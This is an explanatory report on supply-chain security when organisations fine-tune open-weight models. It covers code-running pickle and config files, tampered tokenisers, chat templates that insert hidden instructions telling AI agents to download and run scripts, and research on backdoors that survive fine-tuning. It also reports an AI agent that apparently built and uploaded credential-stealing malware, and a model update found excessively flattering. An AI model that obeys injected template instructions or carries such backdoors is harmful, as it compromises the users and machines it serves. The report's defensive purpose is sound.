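# Security of the training pipeline when organisations fine-tune open-weight models on their own data, and how responsibility is divided with vendors

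## How an organisation fine-tunes an open-weight model, and who is involved

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone may download, run and alter. Some organisations fine-tune these models, which means training them further on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as their own documents, support tickets or code. The downloaded files may contain malicious code, someone may have planted examples in the training data, and a stranger may later recover customers' details from the trained model. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model does most of the work of protecting against these risks itself, whereas one that buys access to a commercial model leaves much of that work to the seller. Usually, the company's only connection to the people who made the components it downloads is a licence.

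Language models take in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute a probability for each possible next token. The weights are the numbers used in that computation, arranged in large matrices. An 8-billion-parameter model has 8 billion weights, which take up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes each. Publishers of weights do not necessarily release the training data, source code or training methods, as Gillin notes in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (2026), and some licences restrict commercial use. A company can therefore inspect every weight in a downloaded model without knowing what text the model was trained on. The base model is the downloaded model that the company fine-tunes, even if the publisher has already trained it to follow instructions.

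### Why organisations choose open weights

Organisations usually choose open models for cost, privacy and control. A company that runs an open model on its own machines can keep internal text away from an outside supplier, and no supplier can change or withdraw the model. The Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* describes usage data in which closed models (those available only through their owner's service) cost six times as much on average as competing open ones but still accounted for roughly 80% of use.

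More developers now use open models than closed ones. In May 2026, the research firm SlashData and Mozilla surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI functions to applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. According to Mozilla, cost and privacy were the top reasons for choosing a model, while 31% of buyers prioritised licensing terms and 26% ownership. However, 51% of the developers using open models ran them in production, compared with 63% for closed models. Developers attributed this to deployment, maintenance and infrastructure, which SlashData calls "the burden of owning the stack", and seldom to the models' performance.

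These figures probably overstate corporate use. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and the figures count a developer who tries one the same as a developer whose employer depends on one. *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) found that open-weight models were still far from the norm in large companies, though more popular in highly regulated industries. Spending records also suggest limited use. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* reports that 5.8% of businesses with AI spending paid for model-serving platforms in June 2026, up from 4.5% in January. Ramp treats this share as an imperfect proxy because the platforms offer hundreds of models, only some of which are open, though many are. The share would also miss a company that runs a free download on its own hardware.

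None of this counts fine-tuning. The *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) from EIOPA, the European Union's insurance supervisor, is a better guide for one industry. It covers 347 insurers in 25 countries, about two thirds of which already used generative AI, mostly in trials. DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026), a law firm's account of the results, puts the share that fine-tune at 21%. Another 38% use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the question without changing the model's weights, and 27% do neither. The 21% includes tuning of both open and closed models, so at most 21% of these insurers tune open-weight models.

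### What fine-tuning changes in the model

Full fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and adjusts all of them in small steps, so that the model assigns a higher probability to the training text. In the notation of Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, training looks for the weights Φ that maximise, over all training examples, the sum

Σ log P_Φ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is an input, such as the facts of a claim, and yₜ is token number t of the text that the model should produce in reply. Every token of every reply adds a term to this sum. Anyone who can write to the training data therefore has some influence over the weights.

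Adjusting every weight takes a great deal of memory and produces a complete new copy of the model for each task. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu and colleagues developed at Microsoft, leaves each original matrix alone and trains a small addition to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here W₀ is a matrix from the base model, with d rows and k columns. B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, so their product has the same shape as W₀. The rank r is small, and the constant α scales the addition. B starts as all zeros, so training begins from exactly the base model.

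A and B together hold r(d + k) numbers, while the full matrix holds d × k (*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, 2023). For a 4096 by 4096 matrix at rank 16, that is 16 × 8192 = 131,072 trained numbers instead of 16.8 million, or one for every 128. Training fewer numbers can be done without losing quality. Hu and colleagues compared methods on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Full fine-tuning averaged 91.1, and LoRA, with 4.7 million trained numbers, averaged 91.3.

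The trained A and B matrices form an adapter, which people store and distribute as its own file. For GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. By adapting only two types of matrix at rank 4, they also cut the size of a saved copy from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The adapter is useless without its base model. An organisation can keep the two files apart and load them together, or merge them by computing W once and storing the result. The merged model runs as fast as a fully fine-tuned one. Merging has a disadvantage for a defender, because it combines two files with separate origins into one. Someone who still has a copy of the adapter can subtract it to restore the base model, but nobody else can.

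### The pipeline from download to deployment

A hypothetical insurer wants a model to draft its claim letters. It downloads an 8-billion-parameter base model and fine-tunes it on 40,000 past letters, which contain names, policy numbers, descriptions of injuries and sums paid. At about 500 tokens each, the letters total 20 million tokens, and training makes three passes over them, for 60 million tokens processed. Building on an existing model is a plausible choice for an insurer. According to DLA Piper, insurers tend to buy standard products for general office work and build on existing third-party or open-source models where they want an advantage over competitors.

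An attacker could want to run code on this insurer's machines, steal its data, alter the model's behaviour, or steal the tuned weights. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a widely used taxonomy of such attacks published by the US standards institute NIST, sorts attackers' goals by the property they violate. The OECD's summary lists these properties as availability, integrity and privacy. Altering the model's behaviour violates integrity, and stealing data violates privacy. An attacker who can run code on the right machine can pursue any of these goals.

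A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular condition, called the trigger, is met. Data poisoning means placing examples in training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Poisoning is one way to create a backdoor, but an attacker who controls the weights before the download can plant one without altering the insurer's data.

Security agencies tend to divide the subject by component. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), joint guidance available from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), lists data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services. The insurer depends on several of these at almost every stage.

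The organisation first chooses and downloads a model, which consists of weight files, a configuration file, a tokeniser (the component that cuts text into tokens) and sometimes program code. The publisher, or anyone who has taken over the publisher's account, can change any of these. Other people can upload altered copies from their own accounts. An attacker at this stage could aim to run code on the machine that opens the files, or to supply weights that contain a backdoor.

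Next, the insurer collects and cleans its letters. Staff export them from the claims system, remove duplicates and mask some personal details. A letter may quote a customer's email or a garage's repair estimate, so people outside the company can influence a small part of the training data. Contractors or cleaning scripts may change the rest. Poisoning is the obvious threat, but theft is also a threat because this step puts 40,000 letters in one folder. They were previously kept in separate case files behind the claims system's access controls.

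The training environment contains the base model, the letters, open-source libraries, settings such as the rank, and the passwords or access keys that the job needs to reach storage. The insurer's engineers can write to this environment directly, and the maintainers of every library the job installs can do so indirectly, though the insurer doesn't know who most of them are. An attacker gains the most from running code at this stage, because a single machine holds the letters, the weights and the keys at the same time.

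The team then evaluates the tuned model by running it on letters held back from training and scoring the drafts, by hand or with a script. This adds test letters, scoring code and perhaps a second model acting as judge to the pipeline, and whoever maintains them can decide which model passes. An attacker who wants to change how the finished product behaves may find it easier to tamper with the test than with the model. Even a test that nobody has tampered with will miss a backdoor if none of the test letters contains its trigger.

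During and after training, the insurer stores checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights or of the adapter. The training job writes them, but anyone else with write access to the storage could replace a good checkpoint with an altered one. Anyone with read access could copy the weights, along with any customer details the model has memorised. An adapter may be small enough to email. If the model has 32 layers and the insurer adapts two 4096 by 4096 matrices in each at rank 16, the adapter holds 8.4 million numbers and takes up about 17 megabytes.

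Finally, the insurer deploys the model. It may merge the adapter and compress the weights to save memory, in which case the deployed model is no longer the exact file that the team tested. Operations staff share control of the serving software with its maintainers, and claims handlers supply the prompts. An attacker who can also send prompts, perhaps through a form on the insurer's website, could try to extract customers' details or trigger a backdoor. Flaws in the serving software could also let an attacker run code.

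### The parties and the four arrangements

Five parties are involved in fine-tuning an open-weight model. The publisher trained and released the base model. A hub, a public site that hosts models and datasets, distributed it. Library maintainers wrote the software for loading, training and serving models. A vendor may sell access to a model, or a service for tuning and running one. The organisation, here the insurer, supplies the data and uses the fine-tuned model.

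One company can fill several of these roles. Hugging Face is the main hub and hosts more than 3 million models, and Gillin reports that Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, bought it in September 2026 for nearly $13 billion. But open-weight models often pass through several rounds of modification and redistribution, frequently across jurisdictions, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Each round gives another person the chance to introduce harmful behaviour and makes it harder to establish who is accountable for it.

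An organisation's share of the responsibility depends on whose weights it uses and where the tuning happens. Four arrangements, labelled A to D below, cover most cases.

| Arrangement | Who runs the tuning | Who holds the model in use | Where the insurer's text goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: open weights tuned on the organisation's own systems | The organisation | The organisation | It stays on systems the organisation controls |
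| B: open weights tuned on a vendor's managed service | The vendor | The vendor; some services let the customer take a copy | The customer uploads the training letters |
| C: closed model tuned through its vendor | The vendor | The vendor | The customer uploads the training letters |
| D: closed model used untuned | Nobody | The vendor | Case details reach the vendor in prompts |

Arrangement A includes rented cloud servers if the organisation administers them. The cloud company is then another party with physical access to the machines. Arrangement D has no training stage but still involves sharing data, because an untuned model can draft a letter only if someone sends it the facts of the claim.

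The arrangements also differ in who can repair a model after release. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o. After outside evaluators found the update excessively flattering and liable to encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version for everyone. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month, because nobody can reliably reach the copies already in use. Under arrangement A, the insurer itself would have to learn of such a fault, find a corrected base model and repeat the fine-tuning.

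Responsibility for monitoring is divided in a similar way. The vendor of a closed model can watch for misuse and enforce its rules on every request, whereas an organisation that holds open weights has to provide its own filters and logs. *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Markovic, 2026) describes a joint paper from October 2026 in which Microsoft and NVIDIA stressed this point.

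Some organisations do not know which arrangement they are in. VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) reports a September survey of organisations with 100 or more employees. Of those that answered the relevant question, 27% did not know, or could not say with confidence, which of their models were open-weight.

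## Downloading a model: files that run code and repositories that impersonate others

Loading a downloaded model can run code on the computer that loads it. The model comes in a folder called a repository, which holds the weights, configuration file, tokeniser and any program code. It usually also holds a chat template, a short script that arranges a conversation into the exact text the model reads. Code that runs during loading has the same permissions as the person or automated job that loaded the model. On the insurer's training machine, it could read the claim letters and the storage keys.

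Choosing weights in safetensors, a file format that holds no code, closes only the first of the five routes below.

| Part of the repository | What can happen | When | Whose permissions apply | Does safetensors prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in pickle format | Python code inside the file runs | While the weights load | Those of the person or job loading the model | Yes |
| Custom model code | Python files from the repository run | While the model loads, if the user allows it | Those of the person or job loading the model | No |
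| Configuration file | It should only set options, but flaws in loading libraries have let it start code | While the model loads | Those of the person or job loading the model | No |
| Tokeniser files | No code runs, but an altered vocabulary changes the model's output | In every reply | Those of any tool or person acting on the output | No |
| Chat template | A restricted script adds hidden text to the prompt | Before every reply | Those of any tool or person acting on the output | No |

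### Weights in pickle and safetensors files

Python's built-in pickle format saves an object to a file as a sequence of instructions for rebuilding it. Python carries out each instruction as it reads it, and an instruction can call a function that starts another program. PyTorch, a widely used library for training models, stores weights in a format that the software security company ReversingLabs describes as basically a compressed pickle file.

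In February 2025, ReversingLabs reported two malicious models on Hugging Face and named the technique nullifAI. Code at the start of each file opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can type commands on the victim's machine. Picklescan, the tool Hugging Face used to check pickle files, did not flag either model. The attackers had compressed the files with 7z instead of PyTorch's usual ZIP, and the pickle data broke off shortly after the malicious code.

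To see whether the damage mattered, the researchers built a harmless pickle that wrote a text file, then corrupted the pickle near its end. Picklescan stopped with an error and gave no warning about the code. Python wrote the text file before reporting an error, because it had already carried out the instructions that came before the damage.

ReversingLabs thought the two models looked like a proof of concept. This is probably right, since the 7z compression also prevented PyTorch's standard loading function from opening them. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours of the report and changed Picklescan to detect threats in broken files.

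Since version 2.6, PyTorch's loading function has by default used a setting called weights_only, which is meant to restrict a pickle file to rebuilding weights. This helps, but Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes a PyTorch flaw, disclosed in April 2025, that let a crafted file run code even with weights_only switched on.

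Safetensors avoids the problem because its files contain no instructions for Python to carry out. A safetensors file holds a list of matrices, with their shapes and positions, followed by the numbers themselves. An attacker cannot append a program to the end either. The loader refuses any file that the listed matrices do not fill exactly, as Düzgün (2026) explains in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*. But the format does not reveal whether someone has trained a backdoor into the numbers.

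Converting a pickle file to safetensors is also risky, because the conversion software usually has to open the pickle first. Zero Day Initiative's December 2025 advisory, *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers SEW convert_config Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, describes a conversion function that ran an attacker's code with the current user's permissions. The security company HiddenLayer found earlier that attackers could hijack Hugging Face's own conversion service and alter the models passing through it, according to TechRadar's *AI models could be attacked, flawed by this Hugging Face security issue*. The insurer is therefore safer downloading safetensors files that the original publisher made. If it must convert a pickle, it should use an isolated machine.

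### Custom code and configuration files

Some models have a design that the loading software does not yet support, so their publishers include Python code that implements it. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading and running models, does not run this code by default. Setting the option trust_remote_code to True allows the code to run, which amounts to running a stranger's script.

A campaign in November 2026 relied on users running code that came with a downloaded model. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that JFrog, a security company, found a fake Llama model that an AI agent had apparently built and uploaded. The model's configuration file pointed to Python files that collected passwords and access keys and uploaded them to the attacker's Hugging Face repository. The attacker had put the same code in two pickle files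 and had also tried to run code through the chat template. PyTorch blocks those pickle files by default, and Transformers blocks the template's code by running the template in a sandbox, which restricts what a script can reach. Some other serving software runs templates without a sandbox. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the attacker's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no real victims.

Leaving trust_remote_code off would have stopped the Python files in that campaign, but it has not always been enough. Pluto Security found a flaw in Transformers (CVE-2026-4372) that let a repository run code even with the option off. The library copied every field from the downloaded configuration file into its own internal settings, including private ones that users were never meant to set. One of these private settings selected the software for attention, a central calculation in language models.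 If its value looked like the name of a Hugging Face repository, Transformers downloaded the Python package there and ran it. An attacker only had to add one field to a configuration file, and the victim would see no warning because the model still loaded normally.

The flaw was present from version 4.56.0, released on 29 August 2025, until version 5.3.0 on 4 March 2026. Pluto Security counts about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions in those 187 days. This figure greatly exaggerates the exposure, because the attack worked only on machines that also had an optional package called kernels, which had about 1.7 million downloads over the same period. Both figures include repeated automatic installations. The researchers demonstrated the flaw but reported no attacks that used it. Still, kernels is common on machines with the specialised chips used for training, and an organisation is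 likely to keep its data and cloud credentials on those machines.

Hugging Face released a fix within 10 days of the first report. The release notes mentioned "a security vulnerability" among routine changes, without a severity rating. The public advisory followed 81 days later. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up around 23% of weekly downloads. An organisation that followed advisories closely would have had little reason to treat the update as urgent before late May.

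Other flaws had the same effect. In June 2026, Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-45946 · Hugging Face · Huggingface/Transformers* described one in which a value in the configuration file overrode the user's choice of False. It affected one type of model in Transformers 5.2.0. A month later, Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reported three more in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models. Together with the PyTorch flaw, that makes six in three libraries between April 2025 and July 2026. Each library's maintainers had documented a setting as safe, and in each case other code ignored it. This record supports Pluto Security's conclusion that organisations should treat loading any model as running code, whatever the settings, and should do it in a container with no credentials and no outbound network access.

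### Tokeniser files

A model outputs token numbers, and the tokeniser turns each number into text by looking it up in a vocabulary. Many repositories store this vocabulary in a plain text file called tokenizer.json. Anyone who can edit the file can change what the model appears to write without modifying the weights.

In *Tokenizer Tampering*, Divyanshu (2026) demonstrated this for HiddenLayer on Microsoft's Phi-4. Replacing the vocabulary entry for the punctuation in web addresses sent every address the model wrote through a server of the attacker's choosing. Another replacement turned a harmless command into one that deleted a file. A third added a command to every tool call, a structured request that lets the model operate other software. In the test, the added command sent passwords and keys from the machine to the attacker. The method also works on models in safetensors format, because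 the vocabulary is in a separate file.

A tampered tokeniser runs no malicious code when it loads, so the damage depends on where the model's output goes. If claims handlers read the insurer's letters before posting them, they might notice a strange link to the claims website. If the model can run commands through a tool, the altered commands run with the permissions the insurer has given that tool.

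Divyanshu warns that the tampering carries over into fine-tuned models, because fine-tuning normally leaves the vocabulary unchanged. The argument holds for the tokeniser file itself, but the report includes no test on a fine-tuned model and describes no real attack. NVIDIA had earlier pointed out a related weakness, which is that common tokeniser software does not enforce the rule that each piece of text should correspond to exactly one token number. Security tools mostly look for malicious code or altered weights. A simple defence is to compare the tokeniser file with the copy in the original publisher's repository.

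### Chat templates and GGUF files

The chat template adds the markers that separate the user's words from the model's and can insert standing instructions. It is a small program, with conditions and loops, that runs before every reply. In safetensors repositories it is usually in its own file or in the tokeniser's configuration. GGUF, a format popular for running compressed models on ordinary computers, combines the weights, vocabulary and template in one file.

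Programs such as llama.cpp run the template in a restricted engine that cannot reach the operating system, but an attacker can still use the template to add instructions to the prompt without the user seeing them. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* showed this in 2025 and found that a repository's web page could display a clean template while the downloaded file contained a different one. TechIntelPro's *Pillar Security Exposes Poisoned GGUF Templates Threat on Hugging Face* reported that Hugging Face and LM Studio, a program for running models locally, did not class the problem as a vulnerability and left checking to users.

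Attackers were using the method by November 2026. Düzgün, writing for the security project Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. The models had been downloaded 2,428 times in total.

The account Mir2k published two of the five. Each file had a Windows program attached after the last matrix of weights, in a part of the file that model-running software never reads. The program gave the attacker remote control of the computer and stole browser passwords. Mir2k first uploaded the models with clean templates, then replaced the templates on 26 November. The new templates made the model begin every answer with a command that would extract the hidden program and start it. The user still had to copy and run that command.

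The other three models came from the account timdedid and targeted AI agents. When a user's message contained the words "What is", the template inserted a fake system instruction to download and run a script. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) notes that loading any of the five models did nothing by itself.

The title of Düzgün's report refers to more than 2,400 victims, but Düzgün acknowledges in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. The number of infected machines is unknown and could be far lower, since infection required a further step by a user or an agent. Five models out of 3.27 million is also a tiny share. However, the scan parsed only 572,184 templates, so it could have detected the template attack in at most that many repositories. The result gives little information about other kinds of threats.

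All five models came from unknown accounts, and most had titles advertising them as "uncensored", meaning that someone had removed their safeguards. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models with such labels in July. An insurer has little reason to choose one, but it may well download a ready-compressed GGUF copy of an ordinary model, and third parties make many of these copies. A template can also affect fine-tuning, because training software often uses it to format example conversations. Any hidden instruction in it could then become part of the training text.

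Reading the template is an effective check because it is ordinary text, so a malicious condition is visible. Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* found only around 2,600 models with distinct templates among more than 180,000 compressed models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Reviewers could read that many templates if someone assigned them the task. An organisation can also supply its own reviewed template and ignore the one in the file.

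### Repositories that impersonate others

An attacker can also impersonate a publisher that users already trust. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (May 2026) described a malicious copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. The attackers had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word. The main difference was an instruction to run a script after downloading. On Windows computers, the script installed a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

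The fake reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considered these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two automatic patterns, such as a first name and surname followed by three digits. A program can download a file repeatedly as easily as it can create accounts. Pluto Security cites the 244,000 downloads as proof that a clumsy attack can reach a mass audience, but the evidence is too weak to support that claim. The fake's ranking does show that attackers can push a repository to the top of the list, so an organisation should not use popularity as a sign of safety.

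Anyone who checked the account name could have spotted the fake, which came from Open-OSS, not OpenAI. That check fails if an attacker takes over the original name. Software usually fetches a model by its account and model name. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that after a user deleted a Hugging Face account, anyone could register the name again and upload a different model at the old address.

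If the publisher deletes its account, software that depends on the model stops working, which at least alerts users. The deletion is harder to notice if the publisher has first transferred its models to another account, perhaps after a merger. Hugging Face then redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so the software keeps working. Once the publisher deletes the old account, an attacker can register its name. The redirection then ends, and users' software starts fetching the attacker's model without interruption.

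This problem also affected customers who never used Hugging Face directly. Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry both offer catalogues that include models from Hugging Face. Saraf and Balassiano found models in both catalogues whose original accounts no longer existed. For each service, they registered one of the abandoned account names and uploaded a model that opened a reverse shell. When they deployed the model through the catalogue, they gained access to the environment running it. On Google's service this was a container with limited access, but on Microsoft's it had the permissions of the customer's deployment, which gave them an initial foothold in that customer's cloud account.

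The researchers removed their test models afterwards and reported no criminal use of the method. They told Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models with missing owners and blocks their deployment. The researchers also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names an attacker could claim. Other software registries have dealt with the same problem. Garrett Calpouzos of the security company Sonatype, quoted in Hackread's *Model Namespace Reuse Flaw Hijacks AI Models on Google and Microsoft Platforms*, calls it "repo-jacking by another name" and notes that some platforms don't let anyone reuse freed names.

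### What hub scanning catches and misses

Hugging Face scans uploads with several tools, including ordinary antivirus software and scanners from outside companies. The Next Web (2026) reports that one of these companies, Protect AI, had examined more than four million models by May 2026 and found about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 of them, or roughly 1.3%. Many of these issues may be harmless, because a pickle file can contain unusual code for legitimate reasons.

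Scanning works best on known dangerous functions in files of the expected type. Picklescan compares the functions in a pickle with a list of forbidden ones, so it misses dangerous functions missing from the list. The security company Checkmarx found several of these, according to ReversingLabs. Scanners also often miss malicious files in unusual packaging. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026), published a year after nullifAI, describes a supposed language model that consisted of a 10.2-kilobyte pickle inside a TAR archive. It had been online for three days and had 108 downloads. Every scanner had either reported no issue or not yet run. The file's size should have raised suspicion, since real language models take up gigabytes.

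Scanners that focus on weights can overlook the rest of the repository. The AI agent in JFrog's case uploaded a second model that contained only Python code and supporting files, without weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Antivirus tools and pickle scanners also raised no alert on Mir2k's files, in one of which compression had removed the patterns that antivirus software recognises. A scan result of "no issue" therefore means only that certain tools did not find certain known signs. Scanning helps to reject bad files early, but a clean result is not sufficient reason to load a file on a machine that holds customer data.

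### Pinning a revision and keeping an internal mirror

Loading software normally fetches the latest version of a model. An organisation can instead pin the download to one revision, an exact saved state of the repository with its own identifier, so that later changes to the repository have no effect. A company that had pinned one of Mir2k's models before 26 November would have had the hidden program on its disk but would not have received the template with the instruction to run it. Pinning also protects against most reuse of abandoned names. An attacker's new repository under the old name would not contain the pinned revision, so the download should fail instead of returning a different model.

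A pinned revision can still be malicious, so someone has to check the files before pinning it. A pin also doesn't cover code fetched from other repositories. In the Transformers flaw, the configuration file named a second repository, and the library fetched code from it. The attacker could have changed that code at any time without altering the pinned files.

An internal mirror closes this gap. One team downloads each model to an isolated machine, checks it there and stores an approved copy on the company's own systems. Training and deployment jobs load models only from that copy, so they don't need to contact the hub and the company can block their outbound connections. Blocking those connections would have prevented Transformers from fetching the attacker's package, and the malicious code in JFrog's case from uploading stolen keys to Hugging Face. A company without a mirror has to keep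 the hub reachable, and ThreatRoundup recommends that it allow downloads but block uploads.

Saraf and Balassiano recommend pinning, mirroring, and searching the company's own code for model names that an outsider could claim. These names can appear in default settings, example notebooks and comments as well as in the main program. Neither pinning nor mirroring proves who made the original files, which is the purpose of model signing. Both also stop corrections from arriving automatically, so the team that runs the mirror has to watch for new releases from the publisher.

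The mirror makes it easier to respond when researchers expose a malicious model. By 29 November 2026, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories from Düzgün's scan, but copies remained on users' computers, and KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found an identical copy of one file still available from Ollama, another source of downloadable models, where it had 173 downloads. If the insurer records a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint of a file's contents) for every file in its mirror, its staff can compare these with the published hashes of malicious files in minutes. Without this record, they would have to search every machine on which someone might have tried a model.

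## Hidden behaviour in the weights that survives or appears after fine-tuning

A model can pass every check on its files and still contain a backdoor, because an attacker can train one into the weights. Fine-tuning changes those weights and often removes simple backdoors. However, researchers have built backdoors that survive fine-tuning, as well as models whose harmful behaviour first appears because of it.

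### Why later training might erase a backdoor

Each training step replaces the weights θ with θ − ηg, where η is a small number and the gradient g is the direction in which the model's error on the current examples rises fastest. A backdoor has an error of its own, which is low when the trigger reliably produces the attacker's output. If h is the gradient of that error, one training step changes it by approximately

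−η(g · h)

When g and h point in opposite directions, g · h is negative, so the backdoor's error rises and the backdoor weakens. When they are unrelated, g · h is close to zero and the backdoor barely changes. When they point the same way, ordinary training strengthens the backdoor.

The insurer's training takes 3,750 such steps, based on 40,000 letters, 32 letters per step and three passes. Neural networks often lose old skills while learning new ones, but the letters almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so no step directly trains the model to respond to it normally. The weights that produce the backdoor change only as a side effect of learning to write letters.

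Some backdoors are hidden in dormant neurons, units whose output stays near zero on normal input. Zeng, Severi and colleagues describe a method for rewriting these neurons in *Lazare, veni foras*. In an 8-billion-parameter model built to operate a computer, they edited seven of more than 12,000 neurons in the last block. The model then issued the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of test runs that contained the trigger and in none of the harmless ones. A unit with almost no output contributes almost nothing to the error on clean data, so training has little effect on its weights. This suggests that such an edit would survive ordinary fine-tuning, although only a test on the tuned model could confirm it.

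A trigger can be ordinary context rather than a strange word. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes altered coding models that repaired faulty code correctly but added a harmless extra line whenever the code came from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. File paths and coding style acted as the trigger. Fine-tuning such a model on correct kernel code would train directly against the backdoor, whereas fine-tuning it on the insurer's letters would not.

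LoRA leaves the base model's weights unchanged, so any backdoor planted in them remains in the model's files. The LoRA adapter may counteract the backdoor, but anyone who later removes the adapter to reuse the base model restores the backdoor in full.

### Backdoors that survive clean training

Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, measured how much of a backdoor remains after two rounds of clean training in three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The models' task was to label film-review sentences from the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative, and the backdoor's trigger made them reply that they could not answer. The first round used clean SST-2 examples, as a defender might if they suspected a backdoor. The second used programming problems and school mathematics, with some clean SST-2 examples mixed in.

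The team compared four ways of planting the backdoor. BadNet trains the model on examples that use rare words as a trigger. BadNet-CE first searches for trigger words that produce the attacker's reply most easily. BadEdit changes the weights directly. P-Trojan, the team's own method, searches for trigger words that make g and h point in similar directions, so that training on the clean task also maintains the backdoor. The table shows how often the trigger worked in two of the models.

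| Method | Model | At release | After clean SST-2 training | After programming and mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| BadNet | Llama-3.2-1B | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| BadNet-CE | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 4% | 17% |
| BadNet-CE | Llama-3.2-1B | 100% | 77% | 29% |
| BadEdit | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53% | 54% | 52% |
| BadEdit | Llama-3.2-1B | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| P-Trojan | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
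| P-Trojan | Llama-3.2-1B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Clean training nearly eliminated the simple BadNet backdoors but had no effect on those created by P-Trojan. BadEdit's backdoors also survived, but they worked only about half the time even before the clean training.

Cui and colleagues measured how closely g and h aligned using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.60 for P-Trojan and 0.20 for BadNet. The order fits their explanation, but the one-step formula cannot fully explain the results. Under that formula, BadNet's positive similarity should have made its backdoor slightly stronger, yet its success rate in that test fell from 100% to 70%. The team calculated the gradients at the model's last layer instead of over all its weights, which may account for the mismatch.

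P-Trojan also depended on the user preserving the skill it was tied to. When the second round left out SST-2 examples, its success rate on Qwen2.5-1.5B dropped to 67%, and accuracy on ordinary SST-2 sentences fell to 81%. Mixing the old examples back in restored both. The insurer has no interest in film reviews, but an attacker could tie a backdoor to a more general skill, such as following instructions. Many teams mix general instruction data into their training to protect that skill, which might also protect the backdoor.

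Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) got the opposite result in *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences*. They used LoRA to plant a backdoor in Gemini Nano, a model with 1.8 billion parameters, by replacing a fifth of 1,000 programming examples with the same request for encryption code. The answer contained a fixed secret key, and an attacker who knew it could read anything the code encrypted. At LoRA ranks 32 and 64, the model reproduced a 100-character key in full. After further training on benign programming examples, no part of the key appeared in any response. The model's perplexity on the planted answer, which would be 1 if it predicted every token with certainty, rose from 1.04 to more than 1,000.

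The two studies are compatible. Lin and colleagues planted their backdoor by ordinary training and did nothing to help it survive, much like BadNet, which also failed to last. Their test was also stricter, because a key has to be right in every character, while a refusal to answer can survive some damage to the weights. Their benign tuning may also have been more thorough, since training lasted up to 100 passes over the data, compared with the insurer's three.

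Lin and colleagues also suggest that their results differ from earlier work because their trigger lay outside the range of the benign data. This is not very convincing, because a trigger unlike anything in the training data should be harder to remove, and theirs was an ordinary request for Python code. Training on other requests for Python code probably taught the model a different way of answering the trigger request.

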